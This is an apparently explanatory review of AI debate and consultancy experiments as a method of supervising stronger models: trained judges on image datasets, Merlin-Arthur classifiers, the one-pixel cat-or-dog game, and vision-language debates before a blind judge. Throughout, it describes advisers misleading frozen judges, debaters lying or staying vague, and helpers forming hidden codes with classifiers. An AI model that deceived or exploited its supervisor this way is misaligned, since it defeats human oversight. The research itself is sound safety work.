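| Rule | Turns | Judge | Judge, shuffled control | Selection | Selection, shuffled control |
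|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism only | 2 | 92.30 | 86.98 | 92.60 | 91.43 |
| Criticism only | 4 | 85.19 | 73.67 | 86.81 | 87.11 |
| Early rival | 2 | 58.41 | 57.85 | 93.80 | 94.26 |
| Early rival | 4 | 58.55 | 57.77 | 88.62 | 88.19 |
| Late rival | 2 | 87.83 | 86.80 | 88.08 | 92.11 |
| Late rival | 4 | 81.35 | 72.48 | 84.61 | 86.43 |

Judge accuracy reached 95.79% with consultancy, higher than with any debate. It was also higher than the frozen judge's accuracy with an adviser of any strength, which peaked at 90.44%. The adviser's selection accuracy peaked at 93.58%.

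For each dataset, the researchers trained 13 judges: one for consultancy and, for each of the three rules, a debate judge and a control judge at both two and four turns. Each figure comes from a single training run, so there is no direct measure of how much the results vary by chance. The early rule gives a rough idea, because its four judges all learned from nearly random evidence and their accuracies still differ by up to 0.8 points. Gaps of about a point between other judges are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

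Knowing who revealed each cell helps the judge much more than that in most of the other games. Under the criticism rule, it raises accuracy by 5.3 points with two turns and 11.5 with four. This seems to support the theory's requirement that a judge know its evidence comes from opponents. But the judge in these games doesn't know which digit the first player named, so it may just be using the first player's cells to work that out.

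Two-turn debates did better than four-turn debates in almost every comparison, and the researchers found no clear explanation. The sampled search may be part of the reason, since it covers a smaller share of the four-turn game. When the players could search exactly against the frozen judge, the number of turns made almost no difference to selection accuracy.

### Judges that see the claim

A supervisor normally knows which answer it is being asked to accept, so in a second set of experiments the researchers also showed the judge the classes that the players named. The table gives judge accuracy (%) on MNIST and on whitened Fashion-MNIST, where debate's lead over consultancy had been largest with the frozen judge.

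| Method | Turns | MNIST | MNIST, shuffled control | Whitened Fashion-MNIST | Whitened Fashion-MNIST, shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | – | 94.42 | – | 75.46 | – |
| Criticism only | 2 | 93.34 | 94.07 | 75.26 | 75.87 |
| Criticism only | 4 | 88.91 | 87.90 | 65.47 | 67.85 |
| Early rival | 2 | 94.02 | 93.32 | 76.10 | 74.30 |
| Early rival | 4 | 88.29 | 88.12 | 67.54 | 65.96 |
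| Late rival | 2 | 94.07 | 93.81 | 75.38 | 75.36 |
| Late rival | 4 | 88.78 | 87.62 | 66.79 | 65.98 |

Selection accuracy is within 0.2 points of judge accuracy in every case, because the judge learned to adopt the first player's answer almost every time. If the judge believed every claim equally, the first player could name any class, most claims would be false, and training would reduce the judge's trust. The judge therefore learns to trust a claim unless the cells are evidence against it, which is enough to make the truth the first player's best choice on most images.

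On the rest, a false claim scores higher than the true one, and the first player names it even though it sees the whole image. Further training doesn't correct this if the judge is already as good as its size and four cells allow. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, the adviser names a false class on about a quarter of the images, although a network that sees the full image is right 97% of the time.

The best debate on MNIST is 0.35 points behind consultancy. The best on whitened Fashion-MNIST is 0.64 points ahead (0.77 on selection accuracy), which is within the variation between runs. The debate judge is sometimes better and sometimes worse than its control, so once it knows the claim, it gains little from knowing who revealed which cell. But this judge has a different design from the one that doesn't see the claim, which could explain some of the change.

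These results largely support the 2026 researchers' argument. Against the frozen judge on whitened Fashion-MNIST, debate led consultancy by 22.9 points at full strength. With a trained judge, consultancy rose from 50.62% to 75.46% and the lead disappeared. The adviser's weaker search may explain part of the rise, but not all of it, because consultancy never exceeded 72.50% with the frozen judge at any adviser strength tested.

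Once the judge is trained, stronger search by the adviser raises accuracy instead of lowering it. In a related set of runs, letting the adviser compare 1,296 masks instead of 324 raised judge accuracy on whitened Fashion-MNIST from 73.5% to 76.6%. On CIFAR-10, going from 144 masks to 1,296 raised it from 45.0% to 47.0%. The stronger adviser seems to find better evidence for a trained judge, whereas it found more ways to mislead a frozen one.

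Debate would win only if the opponent's two cells helped the judge more than two more cells from the adviser, and on these images they apparently do not.

Debate's advantage with a frozen judge may still matter in practice. A person supervising a very capable system would have blind spots that training could not remove, and an opponent that kept the system from exploiting them would be useful even if it added no evidence.

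### A judge that only says "correct" or "incorrect"

The researchers also trained judges to give a single number, the probability that the first player's claim is correct. This failed, although such a number seems close to what a supervisor needs. In ten of the thirteen runs, the first player ended up naming the right class between 9.8% and 10.3% of the time, no better than guessing among ten classes. The other three runs, all under the criticism rule, reached 20.4% at best. The judge's training error still fell steadily, so anyone watching only that error would have thought training was going well.

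A likely explanation is that the judge learned to give every claim a 10% chance of being right. That estimate is accurate if the first player is guessing, but it gives every class the same score, so the first player has no reason to stop guessing. A judge that must choose among all ten classes is less likely to get stuck this way, because it learns something about what the true class looks like even when the claim is false.

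The researchers advise training the judge on the output the debate should produce, which here is a probability for each possible answer. If the judge is a language model that hasn't been trained for the role, they suggest asking it how likely each debater's answer is to be correct instead of who won. They don't know how to extend their training method to open-ended questions, where a judge can't score every possible answer. One idea is to have the judge estimate the probability that each debater's answer is correct and reward it for accurate estimates.

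### One extra bit with each cell

Silent players can show evidence but can't explain it. To test whether a simple form of argument would help, the researchers let players attach one bit, a 0 or a 1, to each revealed cell. The bits have no meaning at the start, but a judge that learned to use them well would in effect be drawing on some of the players' reasoning.

The test used the late rule and a judge that sees the claims. Each game had a control without the bits but with the same number of masks searched and the same amount of training. The comparison is fair because if the judge ignored the bits, the players would choose the same cells as in the control. The last column gives the change in judge accuracy in percentage points.

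| Images | Method | Without bits | With bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened Fashion-MNIST | Consultancy | 73.54 | 72.50 | −1.04 |
| Whitened Fashion-MNIST | Debate, 2 turns | 71.65 | 71.93 | +0.28 |
| Whitened Fashion-MNIST | Debate, 4 turns | 63.76 | 63.56 | −0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consultancy | 45.03 | 44.70 | −0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Debate, 2 turns | 45.94 | 45.39 | −0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Debate, 4 turns | 43.78 | 44.03 | +0.25 |

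Every figure again comes from a single training run, and none of the changes is large enough to suggest that the bits helped. The players used the bits and the judge responded to them, but in the debates, 70% to 87% of the information in the first player's bits repeated the class it had named, which the judge already knew. At most 3.6% of the information in any bit was about the true class beyond what the named class already revealed.

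The researchers can't tell whether no useful code existed or training failed to find one. Four bits carry far less information than a sentence, so the result is only weak evidence about debates in words. On CIFAR-10, the two-turn debate without bits is 0.9 points ahead of consultancy with the same number of masks, but the researchers estimate that a gap of this size is not statistically significant.

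### Classifiers trained with a helper and an adversary

Another risk of training a classifier together with the players who choose its evidence is that they develop a private code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands, both of which show sea and sky. Merlin, the helper, could show Arthur, the classifier, a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, but the patches would not show what makes a picture a boat or an island, since every picture contains both sea and sky.

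The remedy is an adversary called Morgana, who tries to make Arthur give the wrong class. She can show him the sky from a boat picture, and he would classify the picture as an island under the code. Arthur doesn't know who sent a patch, but he may answer "Don't know!", so he learns to give that answer when a patch is ambiguous. Merlin then has to switch to patches that appear in only one class, such as part of a hull.

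Training goes through these steps for each image.

1. Merlin and Morgana each choose a limited number of pixels. They are either search programs or neural networks that learn along with Arthur.
2. Arthur classifies each selection separately.
3. The program penalises Arthur if he doesn't name the true class from Merlin's pixels, and if he names a false class from Morgana's. He can answer "Don't know!" to Morgana without a penalty.
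4. The program adjusts Arthur's weights, giving the Morgana penalty more than half of the total weight.

Arthur also trains on complete images. Like the 2026 judge, Arthur learns from true labels, so Irving and colleagues' objection applies here too.

An experiment with census records shows how Morgana disrupts a code between Merlin and Arthur. The researchers trained the system to accept only men while penalising Merlin for revealing a person's sex. With no protection against Morgana, Merlin signalled sex by showing education for men and working hours for women. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it, but accuracy fell to 45%, about chance.

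Unlike Merlin's score, the 2026 adviser's score doesn't depend on the truth. If the judge learned that the top left cell meant "5", the adviser could use that signal on any image, and the judge would learn from the true labels to ignore it. The adviser therefore takes on both roles, arguing for whichever answer is most convincing, true or false.

In the Merlin-Arthur setup, Merlin's success rate and Morgana's together give a guarantee about Merlin's evidence. Its precision is the probability that another image containing the same pixels belongs to the same class. The guarantee is:

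precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

Here ε_c is how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's pixels, and ε_s is how often Morgana fools him, each measured on the class where that rate is higher. B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and α measures how well Morgana finds the features Merlin uses, compared with Merlin. κ measures how much some features are concentrated in a few images of one class but spread over many images of the other. If both failure rates are 5% and κ, α and B are all 1, the precision is at least 90%. If κ is 6 instead, the guaranteed minimum drops to 71%.

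The paper illustrates κ with fourteen pictures in two classes. The first class has six pictures of a single fish, each fish different, and one picture of six fruits. The second has six pictures of a single fruit and one of all six fish. Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, a code that fails only on the two crowded pictures. But each fish appears once in each class, so a particular fish is no evidence for either class. Morgana can exploit the code only on the two crowded pictures, so Arthur's accuracy is high despite this problem.

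Nobody can yet measure κ on a realistic dataset, so the researchers assumed that it is small and tested the guarantee on pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. They repeated the training ten times to show the variation. The measured precision was always above the guaranteed minimum, and close to it with larger masks. With very small masks the guarantee became much weaker, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. The theorem covers only two classes, so it doesn't yet apply to the ten-digit games.

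## Free talk plus one checkable pixel

Irving and colleagues built a cat-or-dog game for human players, who can talk and lie as well as reveal pixels. They used people instead of programs because they expected pictures more complicated than digits to require language or common sense.

### The rules

1. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge does not.
2. One player must argue for the wrong animal. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing the liar at random, because two people left to themselves might both tell the truth.
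3. The players talk to the judge and can draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge sees the rectangles on a blank background, so they show where something is but not what it looks like.
4. Each player may reveal one pixel during the whole debate. The judge sees its true colour.
5. The judge decides who is telling the truth.

OpenAI released a prototype website for the game in May 2018. The players talk in the same room or over a separate text channel, and the website handles the picture, the rectangles and the pixels. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Debate Game teaches you and your friends how to lie* (2018) mistakenly described the players as revealing rectangular parts of the image. The rectangles don't show the judge what is inside them, and judging would be much easier if they did.

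OpenAI has archived the website's code, *Single pixel debate game*, and expects no updates, but anyone may copy and modify it. Running a copy requires a project on Firebase, the hosting service that stores the games, and a key for searching the photo site Flickr. Irving and colleagues also suggested a version that hides a Wikipedia page and lets each player reveal one word.

### Why one pixel can be enough

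A 500 by 400 photograph has 200,000 pixels, and one pixel alone tells the judge almost nothing about the animal. The reveal matters mostly because the possibility of being checked discourages debaters from making false claims about the image.

Suppose Alice marks a point and says the pixel there is green. Bob can see the photograph, so he knows whether she is right. If the pixel is brown, he reveals it, the judge sees that Alice lied, and Bob wins. If he doesn't reveal it, Irving and colleagues treat this as an admission that Alice is telling the truth, so the judge can conclude that the pixel is green. Alice could make a hundred such claims, and Bob's one pixel would guard against all of them, because he only needs to expose one lie. They conclude that the one-pixel limit is not serious, and that the real limits are the length of the debate and whether the judge understands it.

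This reasoning holds only if Alice's claim is precise enough for one pixel to contradict it, Bob knows that it is false, and the judge treats one exposed lie as decisive. Bob must also still have his pixel. If he uses it early to support his own point, Alice can lie about the colour of any other pixel and he can't prove it. A careful player therefore keeps the pixel for as long as possible.

Some claims are easier to refute with a single pixel than others. If Alice says that a whole rectangle is brown, one green pixel refutes her. If she says that the rectangle contains a green pixel, no single pixel can refute her, so Bob has to ask her where it is. If she says that one patch is darker than another, checking her claim takes two pixels, which may use up both players' reveals.

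Debaters can narrow a dispute about a larger area to one pixel by repeated halving, as in the dispute about prime numbers. If Bob gives a false count of the green pixels in a 64-by-64 square, twelve splits narrow the dispute to a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. People can't count pixels this precisely by eye, but they can do something similar by drawing smaller and smaller rectangles around whatever they disagree about.

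### The cat's eye and the blade of grass

Irving and colleagues give an example in which Alice, who is honest, says the picture shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog.

Alice draws a small, tall, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob could say that the centre is not green, but Alice would reveal the pixel and win. He could agree that it is an eye, but a green eye of that shape suits a cat much better than a dog. So he says that the dog is playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass.

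Bob has not yet said anything false about a pixel. But a blade of grass is long and narrow, so Alice points out that if the green were grass, it would also appear at the top or bottom of the rectangle.

Bob again has a few possible replies.

- He can say that there is green at the top. This is false and specific, so Alice reveals the top pixel and wins.
- He can agree that there is no green there and explain why. Perhaps only the tip of the blade is showing, and the dog's paw hides the rest. Alice can then ask him to draw the paw and say what colour it is.
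- He can change the subject, and the judge can hold that against him.

The second reply lets Bob continue the debate but makes his position harder to defend. Each excuse implies something about the pixels around it, and Bob can't change the photograph to match. Alice only has to describe what she sees, while Bob has to invent a picture of a dog that has the same colours as the real picture wherever Alice might ask him to be specific. Irving and colleagues expect the two to end up at a pixel they disagree about, where Bob has no plausible answer left and Alice can win by revealing it.

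An honest player might win without revealing a pixel. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrate this with a picture of a puppy in front of a brick wall. Red, the honest player, draws a rectangle around a long, floppy ear. Blue says that the animal is a cat and marks a part of the same ear that looks like a pointed one. Red replies that a cat's head would then have to be at a spot where there are only bricks. Blue says that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red answers that the animal is in front of them, because otherwise there would be an edge where the bricks cover it, but the area is all one colour. Blue resigns before either player reveals a pixel.

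Red's last claim would be easier to check if Red had named the colour, because one pixel can disprove that an area is all brown, but it takes two to disprove that it is all one colour.

### Where the mechanism breaks down

The threat of revealing a pixel does little against a vague claim. If Bob says some fur is light grey and Alice says it is medium grey, showing the pixel will probably not settle who is right, since the judge has nothing to compare it with. The players could give colours as numbers, but they would still need words for things like ears and fur.

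Later debates at OpenAI suggest that liars benefit from being vague. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments from the second half of 2019 in which people debated physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The judges found the physics confusing, though no picture was hidden from them. In free-form debates, the liar could often avoid a direct question by pretending not to understand it or by asking another one. When the rules forced the liar to defend a specific claim, the liar could often reinterpret it to suit the argument. Even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the truth.

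To deal with this, Barnes and colleagues let each player question copies of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who can't confer with one another. In the photograph game, Alice might ask several copies of Bob, from just after he mentioned grass, what colour the top of the rectangle is. If they invent different answers, she can show the judge the contradiction. This method seemed to help in Barnes and colleagues' physics debates. Human players can only imitate it, for example by playing in teams of two, but AI systems are much easier to copy.

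Some disputes remain even if the players agree about every pixel. Suppose both agree that a patch is black, but Alice says it is the cat's nose and Bob says it is the dog's dark chest. Revealing a pixel can't settle this. Alice can argue from the surroundings, as she did with the grass, but each step depends on the judge accepting what the surroundings imply. Thin details such as whiskers are also difficult, because a white pixel could be part of a whisker, a patch of fur or a reflection. Bob could also make up a general rule, such as that no cat has a coat of a certain colour. A pixel can't disprove that, so the judge would have to know something about cats.

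An honest player could, in principle, avoid disputes over meaning by describing every pixel. Bob would have to let each true description stand, and the judge could use them to draw the picture. At one pixel a second, a photograph of 200,000 pixels would take about 56 hours. In a debate of normal length, the players have to talk about features such as ears and eyes, so disputes about meaning return.

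The rule that silence counts as agreement also depends on the opponent's ability to find the flaw. This is easy in the photograph game, since both players see every pixel. Barnes and colleagues used a similar rule in their physics debates: the judge was to assume an argument was sound if the other player could not show what was wrong with it. A liar could exploit this by putting a small error in a long argument. An honest player who was sure there was an error but could not locate it would then lose.

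Finally, the judge may not be able to follow the argument. In the photograph game, the judge only has to know roughly what cats, dogs and grass look like. Irving and colleagues contrast this with a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Two players might narrow their dispute to a single step that still contains terms the judge has never heard. Both players may also assume premises that the judge does not accept.

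Irving and Askell describe a case of this from their informal trials with computer-science questions. The players could quote short extracts from Wikipedia, but almost everything else they said could be a lie. The judge misunderstood the question, which was whether two classes of problems are probably equal, and sided with the liar. The honest player didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout, and each player could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. Every judge identified the honest player, including several who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell present the transcript as an example, not as data.

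### Informal play and no formal test

The evidence for the photograph game itself is thin. Irving and colleagues played it informally at OpenAI. They write that it is "extremely difficult to lie" if players know how to play, and that the honest player usually wins. They do not give the number of games, a win rate or individual judges' results, and they leave formal experiments to future work.

They also usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, since detailed lies are hard to make up quickly. Irving and Askell explain that a judge could otherwise easily ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player can read them off, while the liar has to invent them and keep them consistent, so the judge could pick the more fluent speaker without weighing any argument. An AI system might lie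 as fluently as it tells the truth, so we would learn little from a win of this kind about debates between AI systems.

Irving and Askell were therefore unsure whether the honest players' success was a real result, and wary of running a full experiment without designing it more carefully. The game has several features they want in a test. The experimenters know the right answer, the players know more than the judge, there are plenty of pictures, and nobody can list the whole argument within the time allowed. But a judge can easily force the liar to reveal the lie, the game has no obvious connection to human biases, and it is quite unrealistic.

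"AI safety via debate" suggests reducing such giveaways by showing judges a finished transcript instead of a live debate. The players would also need practice, since the test should measure whether the best strategy is honest, and people may be bad at lying because they dislike it or seldom do it. A useful comparison would be the same game without the pixels. If honest players won just as often, their success would come from the difficulty of keeping a false story consistent, and the checkable pixel would have added little.

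Searches have found no formal test of this format since 2018, with people or with models, although they could have missed a version played by vision-language models. The 2026 rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, used the game in which players only reveal parts of the image. In Adhikari and Lapata's debates, models talk about an image, but the judge can't check any of its pixels.

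The closest formal test with people is Michael and colleagues' debates about science-fiction stories, which used quotations instead of pixels. But a quotation is easier to use than a pixel because it can be meaningful evidence by itself, so those judges' accuracy doesn't show how well people would do with one pixel from each player.

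## Vision-language models arguing before a weaker or blind judge

The photograph game needed human players, but vision-language models can describe a picture and argue about it. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had such models debate questions about images before a judge that could also see the images. Adhikari and Lapata (2025) hid the image from the judge in *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. Their debaters talk freely, as in the photograph game, but cannot reveal a pixel.

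### A judge that sees the same image

One of the nine tasks that Kenton and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind used MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions that combine text with pictures such as diagrams, charts and paintings. The researchers sampled 128 questions and kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer for each, so guessing would be right half the time.

Only one of their four models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could process images, so copies of it played both debaters, the consultant and the judge. The judge therefore had the same information and ability as the models it judged.

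1. The program assigns one answer to each debater.
2. In each of three rounds, both debaters write arguments of up to 150 words at the same time. Each drafts four versions, and Gemini picks the most persuasive.
3. The judge looks at the image, the question and the transcript, and names an answer.

In consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser for three rounds. The researchers ran this twice per question, with the adviser defending the correct answer once and the wrong answer once. For comparison, the judge also answered from the image and the question alone.

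Kenton and colleagues plot the accuracies on this task as bars without giving the percentages. They report no statistically significant difference between debate and direct answering (p = 0.11). If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in nine. They write in the main text that consultancy is significantly worse than both other methods, but in the appendix they write that the gap between debate and consultancy doesn't have a low p-value on this task. With 128 questions, an accuracy of around 70% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the image task is weak evidence that debate beats consultancy.

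In a second version of the experiment, the adviser or one of the debaters defends the answer that Gemini would give unaided. That answer was correct on 71% of the image questions. The judge was the same model looking at the same image, so its accuracy when answering directly was probably also close to 71%.

In this version, the judge's overall accuracy on the image questions was about the same after a debate as after a consultancy. Across the tasks, debate made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. At 71% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones by about 2.4 to 1, so debate has to gain 2.4 points on wrong answers for every point it loses on right ones to match consultancy's overall accuracy. Debate might still be worth using in training, where rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

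These results are for one model from 2024, and a current model would probably answer more of the questions without help. The experiment is also a poor test of supervision because the judge was at no disadvantage. Kenton and colleagues suggested that later work could give the judge and the experts different kinds of input.

### Only the questions on which two models disagree

Adhikari and Lapata, at the University of Edinburgh, did this with a judge that reads only text. They used four vision-language models of about seven billion parameters (adjustable weights) each: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of Molmo, Molmo-O and Molmo-D. The judge was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

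Kenton and colleagues assigned answers to their debaters, so one of them often had to argue for an answer it would not have given. Adhikari and Lapata object that this amounts to role-playing and becomes awkward when a question has more than two possible answers. In their version, each model defends the answer it has already given.

1. All four models answer every question in the benchmark.
2. For each of the six possible pairs of models, the program collects the questions on which the two gave different answers. These form the pair's disagreement set.
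3. The two models debate each question in the set before the blind judge.

If the two models agree, there is no debate. The table shows how many questions each benchmark contains and how often a pair disagreed.

| Benchmark | Questions | Disagreements per pair | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (yes-or-no questions on perception and general knowledge) | 2,374 | 621 to 805 | 26% to 34% |
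| MMMU (college-level subjects) | 847 | 460 to 535 | 54% to 63% |
| MathVista (mathematics with diagrams and charts) | 540 | 216 to 326 | 40% to 60% |

Debating only disagreements saves computing time, but it leaves out every question on which both models make the same mistake. The published totals give a rough estimate of how many there are. On MME, Qwen2.5-VL answers 82.9% of the questions correctly and LLaVA-OneVision 74.6%, a difference of 197 questions. They disagree on 625, and exactly one side of a disagreement is right on a yes-or-no question, so Qwen2.5-VL must be right on 411 of these and wrong on 214. It makes about 406 mistakes in total, so LLaVA-OneVision also gets the other 192 wrong. Nearly half of Qwen2.5-VL's errors therefore can't be corrected by a debate between these two models, however good the judge is.

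The design also doesn't assign either debater to lie. Each tries to convince the judge of an answer it reached by itself, and neither has been rewarded in training for winning. When one misleads the judge, it has usually misread the picture. The experiment can show whether a blind judge can sort out honest mistakes, but not whether it could resist a model that sees the picture correctly and describes it falsely.

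### What the blind judge reads

Before the debate, each debater writes a general description of the image. The debate has two rounds. In the first, each debater lists relevant observations, such as the position, colour and size of objects, and builds an argument on them. In the second, each reads the other's argument, identifies where they disagree and replies. The judge receives the question, the two answers, the transcript and both descriptions.

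In consultancy, one model defends its own answer for two rounds while the judge asks it questions. The judge again cannot see the image and has only the model's description of it. Adhikari and Lapata ran consultancy on the same disagreement sets as the debates to test both methods on the same questions.

The judge's instructions draw on research into what makes an argument good. The judge must score each observation, called a premise, from 1 to 3 on four criteria.

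| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The premise counts for or against the answer |
| Acceptability | It makes sense and does not contradict the debater's other premises |
| Credibility | It gives plenty of detail and seems to come from looking at the image |
| Consistency | It does not conflict with the debater's own description |

The judge first keeps only the premises that score 3 on relevance, acceptability and credibility. It then compares these with the description written by the same debater and decides which answer is more likely. On multiple-choice questions, it may also choose an answer that neither debater defended.

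Adhikari and Lapata give an example where debaters argue over whether a picture contains fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. Debater A counts two grey cars and one minivan but wrongly concludes from this that there are fewer cars. Debater B says that one of the two grey "cars" is really a tandem bicycle, leaving one car and one minivan. The judge picks B's answer, "no".

The judge preferred B mainly because A's description of the image mentioned only clouds and sky, while B's included the bicycle and other vehicles. It did not cite A's faulty arithmetic as a reason. A judge can therefore expose a careless debater by comparing the debater's claims with its own description, at least when the description leaves out the objects in dispute. But this only tests whether the debater's account is consistent, and an invented account can be consistent too.

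### Accuracy on the disagreements

The table gives accuracy in percent over the disagreement sets of all three benchmarks. The first column shows how often each model was right on the questions where it disagreed with another model. The next two show how often the judge was right after a consultancy with that model and after debates involving it. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between the judge's accuracy after debate and the model's own accuracy.

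| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 | +28.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 | +21.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 | +5.5 |

Debate has the highest accuracy in every row. Each debate counts in the rows of both participants, so when Molmo-O debates Qwen2.5-VL and the judge sides with Qwen2.5-VL's correct answer, Molmo-O's row improves too. Molmo-O's gain of 28.6 points therefore doesn't mean that debating made it much better at reading images. Counting each debate in both rows is also why the debate column is almost flat while the first column ranges from 30.7 to 55.0.

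The Qwen2.5-VL row is a stricter test. A supervisor who knew that Qwen2.5-VL was the best of the four models could accept its answer whenever it disagreed with another model. This policy would be right 55.0% of the time, compared with 60.5% for debate, so the blind judge adds 5.5 points to the best model's accuracy when the models disagree. Disagreements make up about 37% of the questions in Qwen2.5-VL's pairings, so the gain over all questions is about two points.

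In the same row, consultancy with Qwen2.5-VL alone reaches 59.9%, 0.6 points less than debate, so most of the improvement over Qwen2.5-VL's own answers doesn't require an opponent. The opponent matters much more when the adviser is weak, as with Molmo-O, where debate beats consultancy by 12.8 points. This protection would be useful to a supervisor who doesn't know which model is best, because debate gives nearly the same accuracy whichever model takes part.

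The first column, weighted by the number of disagreements, averages about 42%, which is what a judge would score by choosing one of the two debaters at random. Two models that disagree can't both be right, so the sum of their accuracies on a disagreement set is the share of questions on which one of them is right. A judge that always recognised the right debater would therefore score about 84%. Debate reached about 59%. If the judge rarely chose an answer that neither debater had defended, it sided with the right debater in about seven out of ten debates that had one.

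Judging lowers accuracy in some cases that the average obscures. Adhikari and Lapata report that this happens when the debaters are very unequal, as with Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME. The two disagree on 670 yes-or-no questions, and by the same arithmetic as before, Qwen2.5-VL is right on about 487 of them. Always choosing its answer would therefore be right about 73% of the time on these questions, and a judge that can be persuaded to reject a right answer may do worse. Debate helped most on MMMU, where all four models are weak.

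Adhikari and Lapata don't give margins of error in their tables. There are about 8,700 debates, but many concern the same question. For example, if three models say yes and one says no, the question produces three debates. Small differences, such as the 0.6 points in the Qwen2.5-VL row, are therefore too uncertain to count as a win for either method.

### Winning the debate and being right

Adhikari and Lapata also measured each model's win rate, the share of debates in which the judge chose its answer. Ideally, a model wins exactly when it is right. They call a model "deceptive" if it wins more often than it is right, and "evasive" if it is right more often than it wins. These labels refer only to the difference between the two rates, not to the model's intent.

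In debate, models' win rates rose with their accuracy, and a line fitted to the results lay close to the ideal line, where the two are equal. LLaVA-OneVision, however, won less often on the benchmarks where it was more accurate. In consultancy, all the models except Qwen2.5-VL persuaded the judge much more often than they were right. No model was evasive in either method. The judge in this experiment was too easily persuaded, and having an opponent reduced the problem.

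A win rate that matches accuracy is not enough, however, because a model could win on the wrong questions. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its disputes over yes-or-no questions and wins 60% of them. If its wins were independent of whether it was right, the judge would be correct only 52% of the time (36% where the model is right and wins, plus 16% where it is wrong and loses). The judge's accuracy in the last table is therefore the more important measure, but the win rates still show the direction of the judge's mistakes.

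### Training models on the judge's verdicts

The judge explains each verdict in writing, and Adhikari and Lapata used these explanations to train vision-language models. This is closer to Irving and colleagues' original plan to use debates for training, although here the models learn to imitate the judge's reasoning instead of being rewarded for winning.

1. The judge writes its verdict and the reasons for it, usually in about 730 tokens (words or pieces of words) after a debate.
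2. The same 32-billion-parameter model rewrites the verdict as a short answer with an explanation of roughly 110 tokens. Its instructions are to write as if it could see the image and not to mention the debaters.
3. A vision-language model receives the image and the question and trains to produce this explanation. Adhikari and Lapata used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.
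4. They test the model on one benchmark after training it on explanations from the other two.

Adhikari and Lapata trained on the judge's verdicts for all the disagreements, without using the true answers. About four in ten of those verdicts were wrong.

They trained two of the debaters and two older models that had not debated. The table shows accuracy in percent across all three benchmarks before training, after training on consultancy verdicts, and after training on debate verdicts.

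| Model | Took part in debates | Before | After consultancy verdicts | After debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 56.0 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | No | 67.1 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Yes | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Yes | 73.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 |

The preprint by Adhikari and Lapata reports an improvement for LLaVA-1.5 from 45.3% to 52.1%. The published version has the same individual benchmark scores for this model, but it weights the three benchmarks by their number of questions, whereas the preprint takes a simple average. The weighted figures are higher because MME has 63% of the questions and is the easiest benchmark for most of the models.

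Training on debate verdicts raised the accuracy of all four models, by 4.2 to 7.8 points. Training on consultancy verdicts helped two of them nearly as much, with gains 0.6 points smaller for Qwen2-VL and 1.0 smaller for LLaVA-OneVision. Qwen2.5-VL gained 2.2 points from consultancy verdicts and 4.2 from debate verdicts. Much of the benefit for these three models may come from imitating explanations by a larger model that reasons well, whether debate or consultancy produced them. The choice of method made a large difference only for LLaVA-1.5, the weakest model. Consultancy verdicts lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points, while debate verdicts raised it by 6.3.

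The gains also varied between benchmarks. On MathVista, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.0% after training on debate verdicts and to 47.6% after training on consultancy verdicts. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.5% after training on debate verdicts but fell to 58.5% after training on consultancy verdicts. There were twice as many consultancy verdicts as debate verdicts, so a shortage of training examples can't explain why consultancy did worse.

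Training on the verdicts helped even though they were so often wrong. The 2019 team that trained a digit classifier on debate results saw something similar, and suggested that errors partly cancel out if they don't follow a pattern. The same may be true here, but the benefit could also come from learning to work through a question before answering it. Comparing the results with training on explanations that the 32-billion-parameter model wrote without any debate or consultancy would help to separate these two possible causes.

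Another concern is that a vision-language model trained on explanations written by a model that could not see the images learns to make confident statements without visual evidence. One example in Adhikari and Lapata answers a question about two umbrellas in a boat. The explanation says that the blue umbrella is directly below the black one and "appears partially obscured" by it. Adhikari and Lapata measured whether the trained models' answers were correct and how long the explanations were, but not whether the explanations matched the pictures.

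### Is the judge weaker than the debaters?

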